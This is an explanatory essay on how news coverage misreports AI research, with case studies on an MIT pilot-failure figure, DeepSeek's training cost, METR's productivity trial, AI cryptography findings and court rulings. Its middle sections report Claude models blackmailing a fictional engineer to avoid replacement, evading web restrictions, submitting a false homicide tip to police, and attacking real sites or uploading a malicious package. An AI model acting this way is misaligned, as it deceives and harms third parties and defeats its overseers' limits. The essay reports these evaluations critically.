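Challapally and colleagues also set a high bar, counting a tool as a success only if users or executives had noticed "a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L impact" (P&L is profit and loss). In the appendix, they instead define success as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and say they measured returns six months after the pilot. Under the first definition, a tool that broke even or saved a little money counts as a failure. The Wharton professor Kevin Werbach points out that "unsuccessful" did not mean "zero returns", in a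 post that Raynovich quotes at length in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*. Challapally and colleagues warn that six months may be too short and may understate success.

The 95% figure excludes chatbots. Workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, and Fortune (2025) led a second story with this finding on 19 August. The denominator of this figure also changes, because the report's chart labels the 90% "Employees who use LLMs regularly", although a company could count towards the original figure with only one such employee.

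Estrada also wrote that the research rested on 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, two to three times the real numbers. *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) repeated both figures in *Fortune* three days later. Estrada had interviewed Challapally, so the numbers may have come from him or from an earlier draft. Both journalists wrote that companies succeed about 67% of the time with tools they buy and "only one-third as often" with tools they build, which would be about 22%. The figure in the report is 33%, or half as often.

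Even the 67% and 33% may not be success rates. They appear again, as 66% and 33%, in a table headed "% of Deployments". Because they add up to 99%, they look like shares of one total, which would mean that two-thirds of the tools in use came from partnerships with vendors. To calculate success rates from these shares, Challapally and colleagues would need to know how many projects of each kind companies had started, and they admit that they lack precise data on this. If the two numbers were success rates, the rate for all pilots would have to lie between them, so it could not be 5% or 25% (unless "deployment" means something looser here than in the chart).

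Most readers could not easily check any of this. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on risks from AI, says in a 2026 video that the link to the report led to a form asking for personal details and why the reader was interested. The only reviewer named in the report is Pradyumna Chari, who is also one of its four authors.

The authors also had an interest in the conclusion. According to Wiblin, all four work on AI agents, one as a product manager at Microsoft and another as a startup founder. They advise companies to buy adaptive systems instead of building their own, and name NANDA among the frameworks that will define which vendors succeed. Wiblin faults them for not disclosing the conflict. Kahn also raised the conflict, but saw no indication that NANDA had skewed its results. Raynovich called the report clickbait, but his evidence, a database of more than 130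 published AI successes, is weaker. He concedes that the database is biased towards success, and it could not refute the 95% figure anyway, because 5% of the world's companies is far more than 130.

Kahn's column comes closest to a defence. He pointed out that earlier surveys had similar findings: Capgemini reported in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global reported in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. These figures measure different outcomes and are far apart, but both support the weaker claim that many pilots fail. The corrected NANDA figure also supports it, and a headline could fairly have said that about three in four organisations that ran pilots had not succeeded by the time of the study.

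Kahn also argued that investors had inverted the finding by taking it as an indictment of AI, when the fault, according to the report, lay in how companies used it. He is partly right, because Challapally and colleagues write that the divide "does not seem to be driven by model quality". But Kahn explained their "learning gap" as people and organisations not understanding how to use the tools. In the report it mainly means that the tools don't learn: most generative AI systems "do not retain feedback, adapt to context, or improve over time". That is a criticism of the technology, so on this point the investors were closer to the text than Kahn. The report is inconsistent, though, since organisational design is described as the dominant barrier in a later passage.

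The 95% figure was still cited after it was criticized. Walch (2025) wrote in a November 2025 *Fortune* commentary, *Why your AI projects keep failing*, both that 95% of AI initiatives were failing to deliver measurable impact and that only 5% of pilots reached production. In June 2026 Estrada's story still had its original headline and sample sizes, with no correction.

### Whether the story moved the Nasdaq

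Wiblin accepts that the report contributed to a selloff on the Nasdaq, though he rejects almost everything else about the report. There is little evidence that it contributed to the selloff.

| August 2025 | Nasdaq Composite | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 18 | about 0% | *Fortune* publishes Estrada's story before trading opens |
| Tuesday 19 | −1.5% | Nvidia falls 3.5% and Palantir 9.4% |
| Wednesday 20 | −0.7% | Nvidia falls 3.9% in the morning and recovers nearly all of it |
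| Thursday 21 | −0.3% | |
| Friday 22 | +1.9% | The chair of the Federal Reserve signals interest rate cuts |

(The changes for Monday and Thursday are worked out from the other days' closing levels and the change over the week.)

On the day of the main fall, AP's *Wall Street falls further from its records* did not mention MIT. It reported criticism that share prices had risen too far and too fast, and a sharp increase in bets against Palantir, whose shares had been up 130% for the year going into that day. The MIT explanation came on Wednesday. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*, wrote that the selloff "appeared to be sparked in part" by the report, and that remarks about a bubble by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the week before may have deepened it. That evening's market report, in the Marshall Independent's *Wall Street steadies after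 Nvidia, Palantir and other AI stars trim their losses* (2025), quoted a UBS strategist's view that the study was one possible contributor, and added that high prices may have been the larger factor. A trade magazine that ran AP's *Nvidia, Palantir and Other AI Stars Keep Falling Sharply* (2025) made a stronger claim under the headline, that the MIT warning "could be the cause".

Investors had a full day of trading on Monday to react to Estrada's story, and the index barely moved, which makes it harder to attribute Tuesday's fall to the story. Attention may have taken a day to build, but the fall could equally reflect Altman's remarks, nerves before the Federal Reserve speech, or traders copying one another.

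A one-day fall in prices doesn't show why investors sold. To attribute the fall to a story, an analyst has to estimate what prices would have done without it, which is not feasible when several pieces of news arrive together and the fall is an ordinary size. Fortune (2025) described Tuesday's drop as the biggest in three weeks. If investors had concluded that AI would earn much less than they had thought, prices should have stayed lower, but the Nasdaq had regained about three-quarters of the loss by Friday's close. *Positive Reaction To Powell Speech Sparks Rally On Wall Street* (RTTNews, 2025) reported that it was down only 0.6% for the week. At most, these reports show that the MIT figure was one of the reasons people gave for selling.

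### DeepSeek's $6 million

Reports in January 2025 said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading AI model for about $6 million. They started from a correct number in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which counts computing in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). DeepSeek used 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text), 119,000 to teach the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for final adjustments. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 2,788,000 hours comes to $5.576 million.

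In the next sentence the researchers write that these costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3". The costs exclude earlier research and "ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", which are trial runs that remove or change one part of a design to see what it contributes. The figure is also hypothetical, because DeepSeek multiplied its GPU hours by a market rental rate instead of adding up its bills.

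On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many journalists attributed V3's training cost of about $6 million to the new model. Windows Central did so in *DeepSeek's $6 million R1 cost-efficient model training might be a ruse*. Such reports mistook the cost of one final training run for the cost of developing a model. They also named the wrong model, since V3's cost table has no row for the extra training that turned V3 into R1. TechSpot reported that the claim wiped a record $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in one day. But R1's quality and its place at the top of Apple's app charts were news at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the loss the $6 million figure caused. The figure also entered the American debate over export controls on chips.

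Later estimates support DeepSeek's number for the costs it covers. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that pre-training cost about $5.3 million and found it implausible that DeepSeek had under-reported the cost. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Its dollar estimate is lower than DeepSeek's, at $2.9 million, mainly because it assumes cheaper computing.

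*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave much larger estimates of about $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's total spending on servers and $944 million for operating them. Some outlets then made the opposite error and reported spending on servers as the cost of training. Deccan Herald's headline gave $1.3 billion as the cost of training DeepSeek, though its own article described that sum as spending on servers. The two costs differ because a company can use the same servers for many models and thousands of experiments, and still owns them afterwards. Windows Central's word "ruse" is also unfair, because DeepSeek's researchers had disclosed the exclusion immediately after the total.

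Neither number is what a competitor would spend to build such a model from scratch, which is probably what most readers wanted to know. S&P Global noted that the cost of the final run excludes talent, and Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warned against using it to estimate the cost of leading models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on an open model, uses DeepSeek's $5.576 million as its example of how a single dollar figure can hide the resources involved. The paper instead reports elapsed time of about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. In one stage, the researchers trained four versions on 256 GPUs each for 36 hours to choose a single setting. This took nearly 37,000 GPU-hours, and counting only the successful run would leave out three-quarters of them.

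The figures for DeepSeek's V3 training run have also been misreported through arithmetic and unit errors. The website Live in the Future calculated in 2026 that the $7.4 billion DeepSeek was raising could pay for the run 2,652 times over. The writer had divided dollars by GPU-hours; dividing by the run's cost gives about 1,326. In a test for *DeepResearchEval* (2026), an AI fact-checker and a human annotator both assessed the statement that V3 had taken "2,788M" GPU-hours at a cost of about $5.6 million. The human accepted the statement, although the number of hours was a thousand times too high. The AI caught that error but wrongly objected that DeepSeek's paper contains no dollar cost. It had quoted the abstract, which gives only the hours.

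### Catching the errors in the source

Readers can catch a wrong denominator by checking the table's heading or caption for what each percentage is a share of. If neither says, multiplying the percentages by the sample size often rules out one reading, as with the NANDA chart, where one reading implies a third of a company. Percentages that add up to about 100 are probably shares of a single total, not success rates. Another warning sign is a number that describes organisations on one page and pilots or tools on another.

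Readers can catch a part reported as the whole by checking which items add up to the total. DeepSeek's table has columns for three stages of training and none for salaries, failed experiments or buying chips, so the sum can't be the full cost of developing the model. The words "only", "excluding" and "assuming" near a total usually mark its limits. Reading the abstract may not be enough, because the dollar figure and the exclusion in DeepSeek's paper are both in the introduction.

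A reversed finding is easiest to spot by comparing the news story with the sentences where the researchers explain their result, especially those containing "not". If the story depends on a phrase the researchers coined, it helps to find their definition. Challapally and colleagues define the "learning gap" in the first sentence of their section on why pilots stall, and the first item they list is "tools that don't learn".

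## Results reported without their test conditions or date

A reporter can copy a number correctly, apply it to the right group and still mislead readers by leaving out the test conditions or date. Researchers test one version of a system, with one setup, on certain tasks, in a certain month. Readers who aren't told these details will usually take the result as a description of what AI does in general, or of what it does now.

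Missing dates cause more trouble in AI than in other fields because the systems being tested change so fast. A 2010 trial of a blood-pressure pill is still useful to a patient in 2026 because the pill contains the same molecule, but a 2025 trial of "AI" tested software that its developer has probably replaced since, perhaps before the researchers had finished writing up their results.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

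In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 along with a system card, a report on the model's safety tests. In one set of tests, researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In the system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before a conversation starts), they asked the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

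The researchers designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. They left out milder options, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, because Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred them.

The 84% figure is the chance of blackmail in that scenario. The chance in ordinary use also depends on how often a model has a motive, a secret it could use and no other way out, which the figure doesn't measure. Anthropic described such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit" in the finished model, though more common than in earlier models, and saw no sign of the tendency in ordinary use. This is the developer's own judgement, but it is consistent with the 84% figure.

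Most news coverage mentioned the fictional test setting in the article but left it out of the headline. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* "to avoid being shut down" mentioned a simulation only in the line below. The headline also misidentified the victim, an engineer who worked for the invented company, not for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentioned further down that the emails were fictional, but described them as being about the model's creators. Fortune (2025) did better, putting "in a fictional test" in its summary and explaining the pretend company.

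PC Gamer put the 84% in its headline and said in the article that the figure "requires context". The headline also said an independent safety researcher had found that the model engages in strategic deception more than any other frontier model, but left out which version was tested. The finding came from Apollo Research, a testing organisation, which had assessed an early snapshot, a copy saved partway through training, and advised Anthropic against releasing it. Readers of the headline would have thought the finding was about the released model. Anthropic attributed most of Apollo's results to the snapshot's severe tendency to obey harmful system prompts, which it says it largely fixed before release. In most of its tests, Apollo also told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost".

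The blackmail result has also become dated. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and now claims to have removed it from newer models. A later Jerusalem Post account of the tests gave the year and mentioned that the company was simulated, but it reported a figure of up to 96% of "tested scenarios" for blackmail and other misconduct combined. Readers could easily confuse this with the system card's figure of 84% of runs.

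The blackmail in the Ynetnews headline happened only in a test. The engineer did not exist, and nobody received a threat. The result still has some value because earlier Claude models faced the same choice and blackmailed less often. Researchers can learn something by comparing the models, even if the rate doesn't carry over to everyday use.

### Tests on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes incidents involving real websites, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as only a test. It reports that Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state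 or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency involved, and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model submitted the police tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. The Philadelphia police said the tip, dated 18 July, had gone to spam and that nobody investigated it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

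Bot Mutiny's full headline ended with "During a Test", which is true. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) used similar words, although Anthropic's own title also covers internal use and Southern's summary mentions real forms. The word "test" would have told readers of the 2025 headlines that the victim was invented, but in these headlines it could lead readers to think that the police form was invented too.

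A test intended as a simulation can affect real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Anthropic then edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. A reporter covering such an incident should find out whether the model's actions reached a person or computer outside the experiment, whatever the developer calls the exercise.

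### A measurement from early 2025

In July 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial of how AI tools affect programmers' speed. Sixteen developers with moderate experience of AI worked on 246 tasks in mature open-source projects that they had known for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. When the tools were allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

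The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed AI had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer. One of the 16, writing on domenic.me, gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 40% longer, so the slowdown could have been slight or severe. The researchers randomised tasks instead of people, which let them compare each developer with themselves and make good use of a small group. But this design doesn't make the 16 more typical of programmers in general, and somebody who has known a project for five years has less to gain from a tool that can explain its code.

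*Study on AI Coding Tools* (2025), a blog post that collected reactions, quotes METR's clear statement that its result is "a snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in one relevant setting". But the post also quotes the sentence just before, where METR reported the 19% slowdown and summed it up as "AI makes them slower". That sentence has no date, no model and no mention of familiar projects, so a journalist who copied it word for word would have dropped every condition. Thomas Claburn, whom the post also quotes, wrote that the tools "hinder developers" and led them to hallucinate.

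Scientists and journalists usually report findings in the present tense, which makes it easy to leave out the test conditions and date. The measurement "developers worked more slowly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 in early 2025" sounds like a general fact about programming when it is shortened to "developers work more slowly with AI." The Decoder (2025) opened its report in the present tense, but kept "experienced open-source developers" and gave the date in the next sentence.

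The tools were already ageing when the paper appeared, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. A modest improvement would have erased the slowdown. A task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, so developers would have broken even if better tools had cut the time taken with AI by 16%. METR planned to keep using the same method as AI systems evolved, so it intended the 19% as one measurement in a series. Anyone who quotes it in late 2026 as the effect of AI on programmers is describing the effect of models several generations old, and METR's most recent estimate would be the better figure to quote.

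Old figures keep circulating partly because reporters seldom return to them. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, said that "what is missing is follow-up reporting" on whether AI products worked and whether people adopted them. By the time anyone can answer those questions, she said, newsrooms have often moved on to the next release. The Decoder did return to its METR story, adding a developer's advice on working with language models at the top and labelling the text below as the original article from 11 July 2025, so readers could see how old the finding was.

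### Two cryptography findings in one story

In late November 2026, rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption that protects the internet. Over the next two weeks the public learned of two separate discoveries, and much of the confusion came from people applying a statement about one to both.

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break older systems such as RSA and elliptic curve cryptography. Governments are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, much of which, including the new US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

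On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that an internal version of Claude found. In *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) reported for the news site The Record that one paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and that the other three support the security of lattice systems.

Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack matters in theory and not yet in practice. The result is asymptotic, meaning it describes how the computation needed for an attack grows as the encryption gets larger. For lattices with a fixed number of components, the attack needs roughly *n* to the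 power *c* log *n* operations, where *n* is the size of each component and *c* depends on the number of components. This grows far more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components. At *n* = 256, the formula comes to 2 to the power 64*c*. The panel estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, so *c* must be well above 15. (The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.) The panel called the attack "galactic", computer scientists' word for a method that is better in theory but takes too much computation to use. It expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and regards it as an open question whether the improvements will make it practical against the standards.

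Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, made the general point that "a mathematical breakthrough is not necessarily a cryptographic break". An earlier Anthropic result shows how one detail, in this case the number of scrambling rounds, can separate the two. Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption systems* explained that the company had attacked a seven-round version of AES, the cipher behind much web and Wi-Fi traffic. Cryptographers use this weakened version for research, and the real one has ten rounds.

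The other discovery became public on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA gave no details, so reporters could not tell whether it meant the lattice papers. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told them the warning was about something else. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quoted him as saying the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice results. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

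Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Two days later the *New York Times* reported that the vulnerability was in elliptic curve cryptography, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). The newspaper's sources said Anthropic had known about it since at least October.

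The US standards agency, NIST (2026), mentioned the reports from Anthropic and the NSA together in the opening sentence of its statement, but expressed confidence in only one of them.

| Who commented | Anthropic's published lattice results | Unpublished weaknesses in algorithms now in use |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Assessed them and remains confident in its post-quantum standards | Cited the NSA's warning and urged organisations to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography |
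| CIRG | Attack falls far short of breaking the standards; continue the transition | No comment, as the statement came out two days before the NSA's warning |
| Britain's NCSC | No real threat to ML-KEM or ML-DSA | New and valid, but no immediate threat; migration deadlines "aren't optional" |

Martin's first headline, that the discovery "is not a threat", was accurate about the lattice papers, but anyone who remembered it a day later as "AI is no threat to encryption" was mistaken. Otto's (2026) headline, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, "not a reason to worry", avoided this by naming the research. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) addressed the lattice standards and older systems such as RSA separately.

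The advice from Britain's NCSC was the easiest to misread. Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, quoted its view that the lattice attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer". Woollacott went further in the opening sentence, telling organisations that neither the RSA rumours nor Anthropic's papers should change their plans. After the American warning, the NCSC published a notice advising "urgent action" on the same migration. A manager who thought both statements were about the same discovery would conclude that the agency had reversed itself within days, although its timetable had not changed.

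Martin's second headline, "separate from Anthropic research", was true of the published papers and was the right correction that day. But two days later it turned out that Anthropic was one of the two companies behind the unpublished discovery. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) conflated the findings. It opened with the British government's agreement with the NSA, then turned to Anthropic's lattice method, which the NSA's warning was not about.

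Other outlets overstated the lattice results on their own. The web address of a *Guardian* story of 30 November, which may preserve an early headline, describes Anthropic as announcing that it "has cracked encryption designed to protect against quantum computers". *AI company finds weakness in future cybersecurity* (Ilanko, 2026), a summary from New Zealand's Science Media Centre, reported that Anthropic claimed a way "to break two encryption standards", then added in the next sentence that the attack needs a quantum computer that doesn't exist. That sentence corrects some of the overstatement, but "break" is still wrong. "Future" in the headline is an understatement, because ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company.

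Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026) is phrased as a question, and Deccan Chronicle's *AI Math Breakthroughs Raise Fears Of Cracking Encryption* (2026) reports a fear. Neither headline is false, since people did have that question and that fear, but readers can't tell from either one whether the fear was justified, or for which algorithms.

Experts also made mistakes. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) correctly said that the lattice results did not concern older encryption. But he treated the NSA's warning as support for his view that the world must prepare for quantum computers, a day after Whitehouse had declined to say whether the warning involved quantum computers.

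The rumour about RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA, began before either discovery was public. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) suggests that much of the early talk came from a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which would mean that people mistook a forecast for a report. Aaronson had said that AI labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" and predicted that some would break systems in use. Elon Musk then posted that he had heard from a "few people" that an AI lab could break RSA-2048 (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*). Tangermann's headline appeared to confirm the rumour, although according to the line below it, the announcement might be unrelated.

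The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen the lattice result, said publicly that it did not concern RSA, and Martin called the RSA claims false. They were right about RSA, but the rumour was closer to the truth than their denials made it seem, because AI had found a weakness in a system that protects today's internet traffic.

Basis Desk's *Anthropic Lattice Cryptanalysis* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated, ran on 1 December under the headline "Bitcoin Safe, CIRG Confirms" and said the findings disproved market rumours. The panel's statement doesn't mention Bitcoin. The writer could reasonably have inferred that an attack on lattices doesn't affect Bitcoin, which doesn't use them, but that isn't evidence about other kinds of attack. Bitcoin holders needed evidence about attacks on elliptic curves, which Bitcoin uses in the signatures that prove a payment comes from the owner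 of the coins.

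## How court rulings are misreported

News about courts produces an error similar to the one in the cryptography coverage, which misled people who applied a statement about one discovery to another. A judge answers one legal question, for particular parties, at one stage of a lawsuit, and reporters or readers take the answer to settle a related question. Scholars have measured this mostly in coverage of the US Supreme Court. Four AI lawsuits from 2025 and 2026 show the same mistakes, but they are too few to show how common the mistakes are in news about AI law.

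### What a court decides at each stage

Suppose a novelist sues a chatbot's developer for copying a novel without permission. The developer may begin by filing a motion to dismiss, asking the judge to end the case because the complaint would fail even if every fact in it were true. The judge assumes the novelist's account is true and decides only whether the law could offer a remedy. If it could, the case continues, but nobody has proved anything yet and the developer may still win.

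After the two sides have exchanged evidence, either can ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. A judge grants it when the facts that matter are not in dispute, or when one side has no evidence for a point it needs. A developer sued by a novelist can therefore win because the novelist's lawyers argued the case badly, and a second novelist with better evidence could beat the same developer over the same conduct.

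A ruling's reach also depends on which court issued it. In the American federal system, a trial judge's decision binds the parties, but other judges don't have to follow it, even those in the same courthouse. An appeals court's decision binds the trial courts in its region, and the Supreme Court's decisions on federal law bind every American court.

Only the holding, the part of a decision that settles the legal question before the court, binds later courts. Judges often comment on other questions too, and lawyers call these side remarks *dicta*. A remark is probably dicta if the same side would still win for the same reason without it. Dicta are still worth reporting because they give some idea of how the judge would rule in another case.

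A lawsuit can also end in a settlement, in which the parties agree on terms, often a payment, and no court decides who was right. A party that loses on appeal can ask the Supreme Court to review the case. The justices accept roughly one in a hundred of these petitions and usually give no reason for refusing the rest. A refusal, called a denial of certiorari, leaves the lower court's ruling in place without endorsing it.

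### What researchers have measured

The closest thing to a count of errors is *Supreme Court Decided Today or Did It?* (Slotnick and Segal, 1994), which examined all 41 stories about the Court's choice of cases that American television networks ran on their evening news in the 1989–90 term. The researchers recorded what the Court had done, what the network presented it as doing, and how final the network made it sound. They found extensive inaccuracies and ambiguities overall. The networks did a credible job when the Court agreed to hear a case but a much worse one when it refused. Because some of the stories about refusals were accurate, the researchers found it puzzling that the others were not.

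A likely reason is that an agreement to hear a case is easy to describe, since the decision is clearly still to come. A refusal immediately makes one side's loss final, and "the Court ruled against them" is the obvious way to put that. The study covered every relevant story, so sampling error isn't a concern, but 41 television stories from 1989 and 1990 are weak evidence about news sites in 2026.

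Other studies measured completeness rather than accuracy. Zilis, Wedeking and Denison (2017), in *Hitting the "Bullseye" in Supreme Court Coverage*, describe David Ericson's 1977 study, which found that more than three-quarters of newspaper stories about the Court's decisions did not fully cover the substance of those decisions. Later researchers who used Ericson's checklist rated coverage slightly higher, but still poorly. A story that leaves out the dissenting judges' reasoning, for example, would fail a test of completeness even if everything in it were true.

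Zilis and colleagues collected 1,075 online reports by 29 outlets about the decisions of the 2014 term. They used software to compare the complexity and negativity of each report with those of the Court's opinion, and checked the software's scores against human raters. They treat a large gap as a sign of poor coverage, partly because earlier work links oversimplified stories to mistakes. But the comparison shows how closely the style of court news follows the style of opinions, not how many stories misstated a result. In 2012, for example, "the Court upheld the health care law" was correct though far simpler than the opinion, while a more complex sentence about the limits of the commerce power could have left readers thinking the Court had struck the law down.

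The specialist reporters who might catch such mistakes now cover fewer decisions in print. In *Beyond the Front Page*, Cota, Houston and colleagues (2026) counted the cases that four large newspapers covered each term. The number fell from about 100 in the 1970s and 1980s to between 30 and 50 in recent years, partly because the Court now decides fewer cases. Since 2011, the *Chicago Tribune* has had no permanent press pass and has relied on Associated Press copy for its Court coverage. Over the same years, other outlets gave the Court more attention online. Cota and colleagues measured the amount of coverage, not its accuracy, so it is still unknown whether this shift produces more errors.

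### Reading one step as the result

The best-known error, which took about eight minutes to correct, concerned the Supreme Court's ruling of 28 June 2012 on the "individual mandate", the part of President Obama's health care law that required nearly all Americans to have health insurance. CNN had been running a countdown clock. Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion first explained that Congress could not impose the mandate under its power to regulate commerce, and later upheld it as a tax.

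Bauder (2012) recounted in *News Outlets Don't All Get Ruling Right* that CNN's journalists worked from the commerce passage and announced that the Court had struck down the mandate. The network put "Supreme Ct. Kills Individual Mandate" on the screen, emailed the news to subscribers and posted it on Twitter. Fox News made the same mistake. The Associated Press had sent a correct alert at 10:07 a.m. By 10:13 CNN had switched to a neutral headline, and by 10:15 it was reporting that the law had survived. Meanwhile, perhaps because of the broadcasts, two Republican members of Congress had celebrated on Twitter, and one called the ruling a "big win for liberty".

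Other newsrooms under the same pressure did better. The *New York Times* told readers that its staff were still analysing the decision and did not tweet the news until 10:20. On CBS, Jan Crawford told viewers how much she knew as she scanned the opinion, saying that the mandate might be in jeopardy under one provision but might have survived under another. CNN apologised for not waiting. A Fox executive instead defended the network for reporting the facts "as they came in", but at that point it had only one step in Roberts's reasoning.

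Indian journalists made a similar error in 2017, when the Supreme Court ruled on "triple talaq", which let a Muslim man divorce his wife instantly. Newslaundry (2017) reported that the chief justice read out his opinion first because he was the most senior, and that several outlets mistook it for the court's judgment and announced that the practice had survived. He was in the minority, and three of the five judges had set the practice aside. In both countries, reporters accurately described what a judge had written. They would have avoided the error by first finding the outcome, which is normally in the last lines of an American opinion or in the summary that some courts prepare for the press.

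### Decisions not to decide

Reporters often write that the Supreme Court decided a question it had declined to answer. Vikram Amar, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, listed three recurring mistakes of this kind in Justia's *To All Journalists and Editors Who Write About the Supreme Court* (2024).

The most basic error is to report a court's refusal to hear a case, or to finish hearing it, as a ruling on who is right. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court dismissed a dispute about Idaho's abortion law that it had earlier agreed to hear. CNN ran the headline that the Court "Appears to Side with Biden Admin". But the administration had asked the Court to uphold a lower court's order against the law. The Court decided only that it should not have taken the case yet, and neither upheld nor overturned the order.

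Amar also objects when journalists treat a decision about the Court's power to hear a dispute as a decision about the dispute. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the challengers argued that federal officials had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by urging social media companies to remove posts. The justices held that the challengers lacked "standing", meaning they were not the right people to bring the case. CNN reported that the Court "said" agencies may continue to urge platforms to take down content. The agencies could in practice continue, but the report was wrong about the law because the justices had not addressed whether the practice was constitutional. Amar himself thinks it was, so a reader could come away with a sound opinion on the legal question and a false belief about what the Court decided.

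He also complains that people assume the Court takes a case only to overturn the lower court. The justices do overturn more rulings than they uphold, but they also take cases because a legal question keeps coming up. In 2024, for example, they heard a challenge to a federal tax on foreign earnings and upheld the tax, as the lower court had.

Reading a refusal to hear a case as agreement with the ruling is a more serious mistake than reading a grant as a hint of reversal, which is overconfident at worst. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the justices accept 3% of petitions against rulings they would overturn and 1% of petitions against rulings they would uphold, and that a reader starts out thinking either outcome equally likely. If the justices take the case, the reader should put the chance of reversal at 75%. If they refuse it, the reader should lower the estimate only to 49.5%. They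 refuse nearly all petitions, so a refusal is almost no evidence that they agree with the ruling.

### Thaler: who can be an author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. On the form, he named his software, the Creativity Machine, as the picture's only author and himself as its owner, and stated that the machine had created it autonomously. The Office refused because it registers only works with a human author.

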